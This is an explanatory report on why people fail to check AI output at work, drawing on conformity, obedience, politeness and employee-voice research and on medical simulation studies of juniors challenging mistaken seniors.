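# Social pressure and hierarchy as reasons people fail to check AI at work

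## What a human check is and where it can fail

Many organisations that use AI systems rely on a person to catch the mistakes. A doctor reads the suggested diagnosis before treating anyone, a caseworker confirms a risk score, and a programmer approves generated code. This arrangement, in which a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect, is usually called human in the loop. It assumes that a reviewer who sees a mistake will do something about it. But reviewers have managers and colleagues, and questioning an output sometimes means questioning the person who bought the system or has already agreed with the output. Some reviewers would rather skip the check, raise their concern unclearly, or let the mistake through than do that.

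Polish job centres ran a workflow of this sort between 2014 and 2019. A member of staff interviewed an unemployed person at a computer, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, which was very little for people in the third profile. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a country report on welfare technology, calls such systems "not very sophisticated". The software applied a scoring formula and did not learn from data, but the human side of the workflow was much like that of newer systems. Advisers could override the profile, meaning they could reject or change the software's recommendation.

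So every profile formally had a human check. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes advisers with heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

A hypothetical adviser is three months into the job. The screen shows the third profile for a woman who the adviser thinks could be back at work within weeks if she got a training course. The manager, sitting nearby, has remarked twice this month that overrides attract questions. The adviser clicks "confirm". In the database, that click looks the same as one from an adviser who agreed with the profile.

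### Four steps

A check is a step at which a person can notice an error and stop or correct it. Four things have to happen, in order:

1. The person looks at the output, and at whatever evidence could show it to be wrong.
2. The person notices the error.
3. The person raises it.
4. Somebody with the power to act heeds the objection, and the output changes.

A reviewer with real authority to override can do the last two alone. The Polish advisers had that authority under the rules, but in some offices they did not have it in practice.

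*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires a feasible action and an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to carry it out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four similar conditions: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It also warns of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system. A broken stop button is one example. Another is a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default, so the reviewer can notice a problem and object without changing anything.

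Both accounts explain less about the third step, willingness. Gaube and colleagues attribute it to tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. But the hypothetical adviser may feel fully responsible for the woman across the desk and still not want to contradict the manager in front of the office.

Because each step works only on what the previous one let through, the losses multiply. Here is an illustration with made-up figures. Suppose a reviewer notices 90% of errors, raises 50% of the errors noticed, and the manager heeds 80% of the errors raised. Out of 100 errors, the reviewer notices 90 and raises 45, and the manager acts on 36:

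0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

The check stops 36% of errors, although the reviewer notices nearly all of them. Of the 64 that get through, the reviewer missed only 10 and knew about the other 54. Better detection would hardly help, since a reviewer who noticed every single error would lift the total to just 40%. If the reviewer instead raised every error noticed, and the manager still heeded 80% of them, the check would stop 72%. (Real rates are unlikely to be this tidy. An error that is glaring is probably easier both to notice and to mention, so the rates will differ from one error to the next.)

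*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced the stages at which people's checks of AI-written code failed, in a setting with almost no social pressure. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic tests. In 65 of the 71 such tasks with usable results, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in only 40 did the checking address a risk that mattered for the task. It produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, and the participant recognised what the evidence meant in 30. Participants fixed 26 of those 30 defects and two more by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%.

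That is close to the 36% in the illustration, but the errors were missed at a different point. The participants worked alone and could change the code themselves, so they had nobody to offend or persuade. In 39 of the 43 failures, they never recognised the defect. A manager who knew only that a check stops a bit over a third of errors could not tell which kind of workplace the figure came from, and would need to know that before trying to improve the check.

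### Bypassing, softening and giving way

Social pressure acts most directly on looking, raising and heeding. It can also affect noticing, if a reviewer starts to doubt what is on the screen because a more senior person seems sure. Motives range from wanting to avoid disapproval to sincerely believing that the other person knows better. The reviewer's response takes three distinct forms.

To bypass a check is to skip it, or to go through the motions without testing anything. A reviewer might do this because examining a colleague's work closely would come across as an accusation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes "ceremonial" review, which is a formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, which questions the evidence and reasoning. Much of the review in Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) was ceremonial. Software compared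 tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The pressure on staff came from above and was to produce more, rather than to spare anyone's feelings.

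Bypassing a check is easy to confuse with overriding the system, but the two are nearly opposites. Overriding means rejecting the system's recommendation, whereas a reviewer who bypasses the check usually lets it stand.

Softening happens at the third step, when the reviewer raises the concern so indirectly, perhaps as a question or a bare fact, that the listener can miss it or ignore it. The invented adviser might say to the manager, "She was working until March, wasn't she?" The manager says yes and goes back to the spreadsheet. Afterwards the adviser may remember objecting while the manager remembers no objection, and both may be honest. This also makes the rates in the worked example hard to measure in real life, because the two people would disagree about whether the adviser failed to raise the concern or the manager failed to heed it.

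A reviewer gives way when they believe the output is wrong but approve it anyway, either without objecting or after meeting resistance to an objection. This differs from bypassing, in which the reviewer skips the check and so has no objection to abandon. It also differs from changing one's mind. If the manager points out that the training course closed last week and this persuades the adviser, the two have reviewed the case and the check has worked.

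Pressure can also keep the person who hears a concern from heeding it. The Polish managers who blocked overrides had their own superiors to worry about.

### Different causes, the same approval

Most systems that require human approval log the approvals, but a logged approval doesn't establish that the reviewer checked the output. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment. They point out that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is good or because the review is ceremonial. If the output was wrong, an approval can mean that the reviewer did not look, trusted the system, or disagreed and kept quiet.

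Automation bias is a well-studied form of trust in the system. It means following an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a broader formal definition, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, or omission, where someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that produced both. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no such software.

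Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three elements shared by most definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. Complacency overlaps with not looking, but a reviewer who has time to look and sees no need differs from one who wants to look but is too overworked.

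Offices can have the same approval rate even if their checks fail in different ways or don't fail at all. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a system makes 2,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and that reviewers never reject a correct one. In the office from the worked example, the check stops 36 errors, so the log contains 1,964 approvals, a rate of 98.2%. If reviewers in another office open only 36% of the files but catch and correct every error in them, the approval rate is also 98.2% on average. The rate is the same in an office where reviewers open every file but believe the system over the evidence in 64 of the 100 wrong cases. It is also the same in an office with no checking problem, where a better system makes only 36 errors and reviewers stop them all.

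The remedy depends on why the check fails. Reviewers who do not look need more time, smaller caseloads and targets they can meet without skipping the reading. Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. Extra time may do little for reviewers who trust the system too much. For them, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people reach their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation, and Sterz and colleagues suggest training that shows reviewers system errors before they have to catch them in live work.

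Neither measure does much for the reviewer who disagreed and kept quiet, because that reviewer has already found the error and needs a safe way to raise it. The EDPS argues that people can use their power over a system only if they do not fear consequences from their organisation for overriding it. Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must file a report after every override may also decide not to override because they lack a good explanation. One measure in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would require a written reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option.

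In *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish profiling system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that lead staff to over-rely on such systems. She finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how frontline staff oversee them. An employer who blames every bad approval on misplaced trust will tend to buy training, which would not have helped an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

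An office can't tell from the log alone which problem it has. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often they override or escalate. Review time was informative in the programming experiment, where participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Asking reviewers how confident they were would have been close to useless, since Dissanayake and colleagues recorded confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

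A high override rate doesn't prove that human checks are working either. GISWatch reports that some staff at the Polish job centres adjusted a profile to meet the expectations of the unemployed person in front of them. In the log, these changes would have looked like independent judgement, though staff may have been responding to a different kind of social pressure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons given, the time spent and reviews of individual cases.

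A planted error can show that a check failed without showing why. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on the error and then approves it, the employer still does not know whether the reviewer believed the system or was afraid to contradict someone. The surest way to find out is to ask, in a setting where the reviewer can answer honestly without being penalized. Transcripts of conversations at work can also help. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A list of final decisions would not reveal that reasoning, though a transcript still leaves out any objection that nobody voiced.

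No single method covers all four steps, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Psychological theory can explain why someone who is sure of an error would keep quiet. In experiments, in medicine or with AI advice, researchers can plant a known error and count who objects. Surveys and interviews can uncover cases where people kept quiet and no log shows it, but they rely on people's memories. Phishing drills show what people do when a request seems to come from the boss, and research on double checks and automation shows what they do when another person or a machine shares the work of checking. Field studies of deployed systems have the real managers and caseloads that experiments lack, but they often cannot establish which recommendations were wrong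 or what the person who approved them was thinking.

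## Why people hold back an objection they believe is right

Some people will give an answer they can see is wrong if everyone else in the room has just given it. The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated this in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) with a task that is almost impossible to get wrong. Students in a classroom took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a line on another card. All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real participant heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

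Across 123 participants, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 rounds were wrong. Students who wrote their answers down without hearing anyone else's were wrong less than 1% of the time. Twenty-nine participants never went along with the group, while 35 did on eight or more rounds, including six who did every time.

The group put no open pressure on participants, because Asch had told his helpers not to argue, look directly at the participant or act surprised. Participants judged the lines correctly when they were interviewed afterwards and shown some of them again. Many had seen the right answer all along but had not wanted to look odd or defective in front of the others. One man who had gone along ten times said it was "more pleasant to agree than to disagree". Others had begun to wonder whether something was wrong with their eyes, and gave the group the benefit of the doubt. Another participant,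 who had gone along three times, insisted that he had done it only once, so people may also underreport how often they keep quiet when a survey asks them.

People who held out were uncomfortable too. Of the 44 participants Asch asked, 82% said the disagreements had concerned them, and their answers were unrelated to how often they gave way.

### Two reasons to go along

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separates two motives that the interviews mix. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations and avoid their disapproval, whatever one believes. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but an employee can agree aloud with a manager while privately disagreeing, or accept a fact from a rival they have no wish to please.

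To pull the motives apart, Deutsch and Gerard ran variations of Asch's task with 101 students, each of whom faced 24 rounds with a wrong majority. Participants who sat face to face with three of the experimenters' helpers made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed what everyone else had chosen. They averaged 5.92 errors, so hiding people from one another removed only about a sixth of the effect. (Some participants did not realise that their answers were anonymous, so real anonymity would probably have done more.)

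A third version kept the partitions and offered theatre tickets to the five most accurate of twenty groups. The prize more than doubled the errors, to 12.47. Seven of the 15 participants mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to their group, and nobody in the version without a prize did. The prize could also have made the other players seem more careful and so more believable. The samples were small, and the groups existed only for the length of the experiment.

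Participants made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers down first. Doing so on paper that nobody would collect cut face-to-face errors from 7.08 to 1.67. A wipe-clean pad that only the participant would see worked less well, cutting errors behind the partitions from 5.92 to 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink on paper felt like something other people might read. Their result lends some support to asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see a system's recommendation, although the influence in this study came from other people.

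### Saying no to someone in charge

Asch's participants faced pressure from their equals, while Stanley Milgram (1963) studied pressure from someone in authority. An experimenter told each participant, in the role of "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, with the shocks rising to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

Milgram is best known for a version in which 25 of 40 people went all the way, but he ran 23 versions with very different results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants reached the maximum. Some of the versions were:

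| Version | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, audibly protesting | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

People were much more likely to stop when others refused too. When two colleagues refused, 36 of 40 people stopped. Asch's line of work suggests the same. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, a single ally can be enough to weaken a majority's influence.

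Psychologists still disagree about why so many people obeyed in Milgram's experiments. Milgram's explanation was an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of an authority and stop feeling responsible for what they do. According to a rival account, "engaged followership", participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and the science. Birney, Reicher and colleagues tested this account in *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), using an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, people persisted longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not reproduce the difference.

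Recordings of Milgram's sessions also cast doubt on the idea that participants obeyed out of devotion to science. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Participants who went to the end broke the rules of the supposed memory test in 48.4% of shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually refused had broken the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. People who cared about the memory study would presumably have followed its rules more closely, though the tapes don't show whether stress or something else caused the lapses.

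A third explanation, closer to what happens in an office, is that Milgram's participants dreaded the confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, quote Milgram's remark that participants feared appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off to the experimenter's face. They also cite a comparison of versions of his experiment, in which an average of 11.25% of people went to the end when they could stop without a direct clash, against 54.61% when stopping meant a clash. The versions also differed in other ways, so the clash may not explain the whole gap. Grzyb and Dolinski still think that many participants were in an agentic state.

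A reviewer can let an error through by saying nothing, which is easier than continuing to press switches while someone screams, as Milgram's participants had to do.

### Correcting someone without insulting them

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) explains why even a mild correction can feel like a confrontation. Everyone has "face", a public standing that they want others to respect. It includes the wish for approval and the wish not to be imposed on. A correction threatens both, because it implies that the listener has made a mistake and calls on them to do something about it.

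In Brown and Levinson's account, the threat a remark poses is the sum of three things: the social distance between speaker and listener, the listener's power over the speaker, and how serious an imposition their culture considers the remark. As the threat grows, speakers go from a blunt statement to politer wording, then to a hint, and finally to silence.

A hint is useful because the speaker can deny having meant it. If the manager in the Polish job centre bristles when the adviser asks, "She was working until March, wasn't she?", the adviser can say it was only a question about a date. If Brown and Levinson are right, objections get vaguer as the listener gets more senior, so the people with the most power to correct an error tend to receive the least clear warning. Their examples, which came from everyday talk in English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language, are good evidence of how people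 phrase awkward remarks but much weaker evidence of how often people decide to say nothing.

Turning down someone's advice can also threaten their face, even without any criticism. In *Insinuation anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) use the title phrase for the worry that refusing advice will signal distrust of the adviser. The worry gets worse when the adviser has just admitted having something to gain, because a refusal then looks like an accusation of bias.

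In an experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man paid 253 passengers for a short survey and let them choose between $5 in cash and a lottery worth $4.72 on average. With no advice, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it and mentioned that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42% did, although they reported trusting him less. When he instead mentioned that the lottery carried some risk, 17% chose it, so the extra conversation did not cause the increase.

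This result calls for caution. The increase came from women, 15% of whom followed the recommendation without the disclosure and 47% with it. For men, the figures were 32% and 29%. The rise in reported insinuation anxiety was small and fell just short of statistical significance. Some passengers may also have wanted to help the man earn his bonus. *The Burden of Disclosure*, an earlier paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosure lowered trust but could increase the pressure to comply, because people felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests.

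Three other experiments in *Insinuation anxiety* asked people to imagine a doctor who disclosed a conflict of interest, such as a referral fee. Trust fell and anxiety rose each time, but participants were no more willing to follow the advice, and in two of the experiments they were less willing. The researchers suspect that people underestimate how awkward a refusal is until they are facing someone. In one of these experiments, participants were less anxious and less inclined to follow the advice when the disclosure came on a sheet from the clinic's receptionist than when it came from the doctor.

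None of the experiments involved colleagues or software, but a very similar situation can arise at work. Suppose a manager tells the team, "I had to fight to get this system approved." This honest remark gives reviewers a reason to doubt the manager's confidence in the system, but it also makes that doubt harder to express, because rejecting the system's output now reflects badly on the manager.

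### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Researchers who study "employee voice", which means raising concerns and suggestions at work, have mostly treated speaking up as a decision. Elizabeth Morrison, who wrote some of the field's main reviews, emphasises that people judge whether speaking up will do any good and whether it is safe. However, people often keep quiet without reconsidering either question.

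Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue that people carry around taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place. In interviews at a large corporation, they found such beliefs behind a reluctance to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. A reader's summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five:

- The boss will take criticism of a thing as criticism of the boss.
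- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

The second belief could be a particular problem for people who review AI output. An experienced caseworker may sense that a score is wrong without being able to say why, and if they wait for proof, the decision will often take effect before they object. The first belief matters if the boss chose the system.

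According to Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, employees absorb these beliefs over time from their dealings with authority, and *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives* mentions a proposal that they begin in early socialisation. If so, a manager who welcomes objections may still hear none, because the staff learned their caution from someone else. *A Multi-Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* presents these beliefs as a complement to accounts in which employees deliberately weigh the risk of speaking up against its effectiveness.

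### Weighing up an objection

A simple inequality can put these pieces together. It is an illustration, not a formula from any of the studies, and nobody has measured its terms. A reviewer objects if

p × h × V > S + (1 − p) × W

- p is the chance, in the reviewer's eyes, that the output is wrong.
- h is the chance that someone will heed the objection.
- V is what stopping the error is worth to the reviewer.
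- S is the social cost of objecting at all.
- W is the added cost of objecting and turning out to be wrong.

The left side is the reviewer's expected gain, since an objection helps only if there is an error and somebody acts on the objection. The right side is the expected loss. The reviewer incurs S in any case and W only if the output was fine.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance of an error and a 50% chance of being heeded, with V = 100, S = 5 and W = 20. The expected gain from speaking up is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 and the expected loss is 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19, so the reviewer keeps quiet. In a friendlier office, S is 1 and W is 10. The gain is still 15, but the loss falls to 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, so the reviewer speaks up.

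Rearranging the terms gives the confidence a reviewer needs before it is worth objecting:

p > (S + W) ÷ (h × V + W)

That threshold is 25 ÷ 70, or about 36%, in the first office and 11 ÷ 60, or about 18%, in the friendlier one. People in the first office therefore never voice suspicions that fall between those two levels, many of which would turn out to be correct.

Both of those reviewers think the output is probably fine. Someone who is nearly sure of an error would speak up in either office, unless objecting seemed pointless. In a job centre whose manager has all but banned overrides, the chance that an objection succeeds (h) might be 5%. An adviser who is 90% sure that a profile is wrong expects to gain 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 by objecting and to lose 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the adviser clicks "confirm". Training the adviser to spot errors could at most raise their certainty (p) to 100%,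 at which point the expected gain and loss would both be 5.

Normative pressure works mainly through S and W, while informational influence lowers p. In the ferry experiment, the adviser's disclosure probably raised both p and S, because it gave passengers more reason to distrust the advice and to feel awkward about refusing it. For many of the women, the awkwardness seems to have outweighed their distrust.

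V measures only the value to the reviewer, and other people usually have more at stake. A wrong profile might leave the unemployed woman without months of income and the adviser with a bad conscience. If V included her loss and came to 400, the gain in the first example would be 60, and the adviser should clearly object. An adviser can therefore weigh the personal consequences sensibly and still stay silent when almost everyone affected would want an objection.

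Few people do this calculation at work. Where an unspoken rule applies, a reviewer may never make the comparison, and lowering S will do little until people notice the change.

### When deferring is reasonable

A much simpler explanation for a junior's silence is that seniors usually know more. Deutsch and Gerard found it unsurprising that people treat others' judgments as evidence, since everyone learns from birth that those judgments are often reliable. They observed that a participant in Asch's experiment whose eyes were shut might safely bet their life on the group's unanimous judgment. They added that a trusted measuring instrument could have the same effect. A person might therefore conform to AI advice even with nobody there to offend.

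How far this goes depends on how often each person is right. Suppose, for another example, that a senior gets 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, a junior gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, the senior makes 50 errors, and the junior is right in 40 of those cases. The junior is wrong in 190 of the 950 cases the senior gets right. So they disagree 230 times, and the junior is right in 40 of those disagreements, or about 17%.

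A junior who knows these figures should believe the senior in most disagreements. Even in the friendlier office, the 17% falls just below the 18% needed to speak up, so a junior there could stay silent because of good reasoning, without any fear.

But if the junior always defers, the check catches none of the 50 errors. If the junior mentions every disagreement, the senior hears about 40 of them, along with 190 false alarms. That may be well worth it if each disagreement takes a ten-second question, but too much if each takes a meeting. Either way, believing that the senior is probably right is no reason for the junior to hide what they have seen. The averages are also a poor guide when the junior knows something specific, such as what is in a letter the senior has not opened.

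The experiments suggest that reasonable deference is a large part of the story but can't be all of it. Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous participants still made most of the errors that the face-to-face ones did, which fits informational influence. Asch's participants, however, often went against what they clearly saw. Some of them suspected that the others were just copying the first person to answer. Seven people who copy are worth no more as evidence than one, yet some participants gave this as their reason for going along, while others took it as a reason to hold out. (An output that three colleagues have already approved raises the same question.)

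In Milgram's study, obedience fell from 25 in 40 participants to 9 in 40 when the experimenter left the room, although he knew as much about the study as before. The ferry result is the hardest to explain as deference to expertise, because compliance doubled as trust fell. However, it comes from a single experiment, and the effect appeared only in women.

An employer can test the explanations more directly by asking reviewers for their verdicts in private, before anyone senior has given an opinion, and again in front of the team. A reviewer who calls the output wrong in private but fine in public may have been persuaded by a senior colleague or may be afraid to disagree. Asking once more in private would help to tell which, because a reviewer who still thinks the output is wrong was not persuaded.

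## Medical experiments in which a senior is wrong

Medical researchers have often staged a mistake by a senior clinician to see whether a junior would object. Usually an actor plays the senior and a mannequin stands in for the patient. Because the mistake is scripted, the researchers know the senior is wrong, which they could seldom be sure of when studying real decisions.

### An order by telephone

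The best-known experiment of this kind took place on real wards, with nurses who did not know they were in a study. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling's team had a "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and ask each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. None of the nurses had met him. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules banned medication orders by telephone.

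Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. (A hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient, and the pills were harmless.)

About half of the 21 nurses had not noticed that the dose was too high and so had no reason to object. Obedience, the usual explanation, therefore doesn't fully account for the result. The other nurses noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, which is informational influence. Fear of annoying a doctor may also have played a part, since the nurses said in interviews afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Hofling's team staged the same call every time, so the results can't separate these causes.

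The result also complicates the idea that people obey mainly to avoid a face-to-face clash. Nearly every nurse went along with Dr Smith even though he spoke to them only by telephone, whereas most of Milgram's participants did not go along with the experimenter once he had left the room. However, the nurses expected Dr Smith on the ward within minutes.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call with 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues first.

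Two of those changes would plausibly make refusing easier. A nurse who has given Valium many times can recognise a dangerous dose without relying on a label, and a colleague can confirm the suspicion and share the awkwardness of acting on it. The effect of a familiar name is harder to guess, since a doctor the nurse knows may be easier to question or riskier to annoy. Rank and Jacobson changed everything at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Together, the two experiments show that the 95% figure, which textbooks often quote, applies to one particular set of conditions.

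Hofling's team also described the call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. The comparison is rough, because most of this group were students and none had an impatient doctor on the phone. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how readily they speak up.

According to Simply Psychology, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior doctor give 48 pediatric resuscitation teams a wrong drug order. Half of the teams followed it, a rate between those of the two telephone studies. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor came across as more hierarchical, but the researchers did not assign the actor's manner at random, so something else may explain the link.

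### A surgeon who asks for opinions

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports an experiment that assigned the senior's manner at random. The researchers used a keyhole surgery simulator to teach 55 medical students two basic steps, burning tissue and then cutting it. Each student then helped a senior surgeon remove a fallopian tube in a simulated operation.

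The surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 of the students, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard a discouraging script, with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise identical. At one point the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first.

The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, level of training or sex, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group having more bold students.

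Ignorance is unlikely to explain it either, because every student had practised the correct order. A student might have thought that an experienced surgeon had some good reason to skip a step. But students in both groups could think that, and the surgeon was equally experienced in both. The main difference was how welcome a question seemed. (A surgeon who gives curt orders may also seem more certain, so informational influence could account for part of the gap.)

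Fifty-five students are enough to show that the effect exists but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 30 to 75 percentage points. Even 30 points would be a big effect for a few sentences to have.

A more serious limitation is that the study had no neutral group, in which the surgeon neither encouraged nor discouraged students. Suppose that 75% of students would have challenged a neutral surgeon. Then the encouragement added very little, and the lesson is mainly that seniors should not discourage juniors. If only 35% would have, most of the gap came from the encouragement. In their conclusion, the researchers stress the harm done by a discouraging environment, but their results fit either possibility.

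### Friendlier teams that made little difference

Two experiments with anaesthesia trainees, who were qualified doctors, produced less hopeful results.

*Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes an experiment in which a supervisor ordered trainees to give a blood transfusion to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances, for religious reasons. The supervisor was an actor, but the trainees believed he or she was a new specialist at their hospital. Some trainees worked in a simulated team with a steep hierarchy and others in one that behaved more like a group of equals. Most trainees in both kinds of team gave the blood.

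The trainees' objections were no stronger in the more equal team. Their own seniority mattered more. Trainees in their final year typically made an effective challenge, while second-years typically asked one question or made one statement and then said no more. In an account very close to Milgram's agentic state, one trainee who had connected the bag of blood to the drip said in a later interview that he had not really given the blood, because someone else had made the decision.

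Deference may not fully explain the result. The patient was in a life-threatening crisis, and some trainees may have found it hard to withhold blood whatever the supervisor said.

In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) varied the supervising consultant's manner. Thirty-four trainees faced an airway emergency with an actor who played the consultant as either strict and dismissive or open and inclusive. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions, giving the trainees four opportunities to challenge them. The researchers scored each challenge, giving higher scores to more effective ones.

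*Power and conflict* reports that the median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. If the consultant's manner made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, which is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). With so few trainees, missing significance is weak evidence that manner doesn't matter, and the difference was in the expected direction. The lowest best score was 2.5 in the open group and 1.0 in the strict group. But even with the open consultant, trainees mostly failed to challenge effectively.

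The surgeon's script may have had such a large effect because it was explicit. A junior who works with a pleasant consultant still has to guess how the consultant will react to being told "you're wrong", whereas one who has been told "your opinion is important" has less to guess. The surgical mistake was also unusually clear, since it reversed a two-step rule that the students had just practised, and there was no emergency to manage. The surgical experiment measured whether a student stopped, while the anaesthesia studies scored how well trainees challenged their seniors. With samples this small, chance could also account for some of the disagreement between the results.

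### How residents word an objection

Counting only whether people objected misses the many ways they can half-object. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) studied these by putting eight residents (doctors in specialist training) in a simulated delivery room. The baby's heart-rate tracing showed the need for an urgent caesarean section, but the supervising doctor would not act. Each resident then discussed the scenario in a 30- to 45-minute interview.

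The "supervisor" was another resident, a year or two further along, whom the participants knew and had worked with in two other simulations that day. They still felt the hierarchy. One participant said "I did not challenge" and explained that the other doctor was a member of staff, while the participant was in a training programme.

Garber and colleagues sorted the residents' wording into three strategies. The examples in this table are invented:

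| Strategy | What the resident does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | Reports the facts and leaves the decision to the senior | "The heart rate just dropped again." |
| Interpretive | Presents the facts so as to lead the senior to the right decision | "That's the third drop, and this one took longer to recover." |
| Advocative | Says what should happen and pushes for it | "She needs a caesarean now. I'm calling the charge nurse." |

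Messaging and interpretive wording are ways of softening an objection. One resident who used messaging said, "I feel like I've communicated the situation," and trusted that the supervisor had grounds for waiting. Another wanted to raise the alarm in a way that let supervisors "come up with the decision on their own". A third avoided explicit wording such as "this baby might die", although that was the danger.

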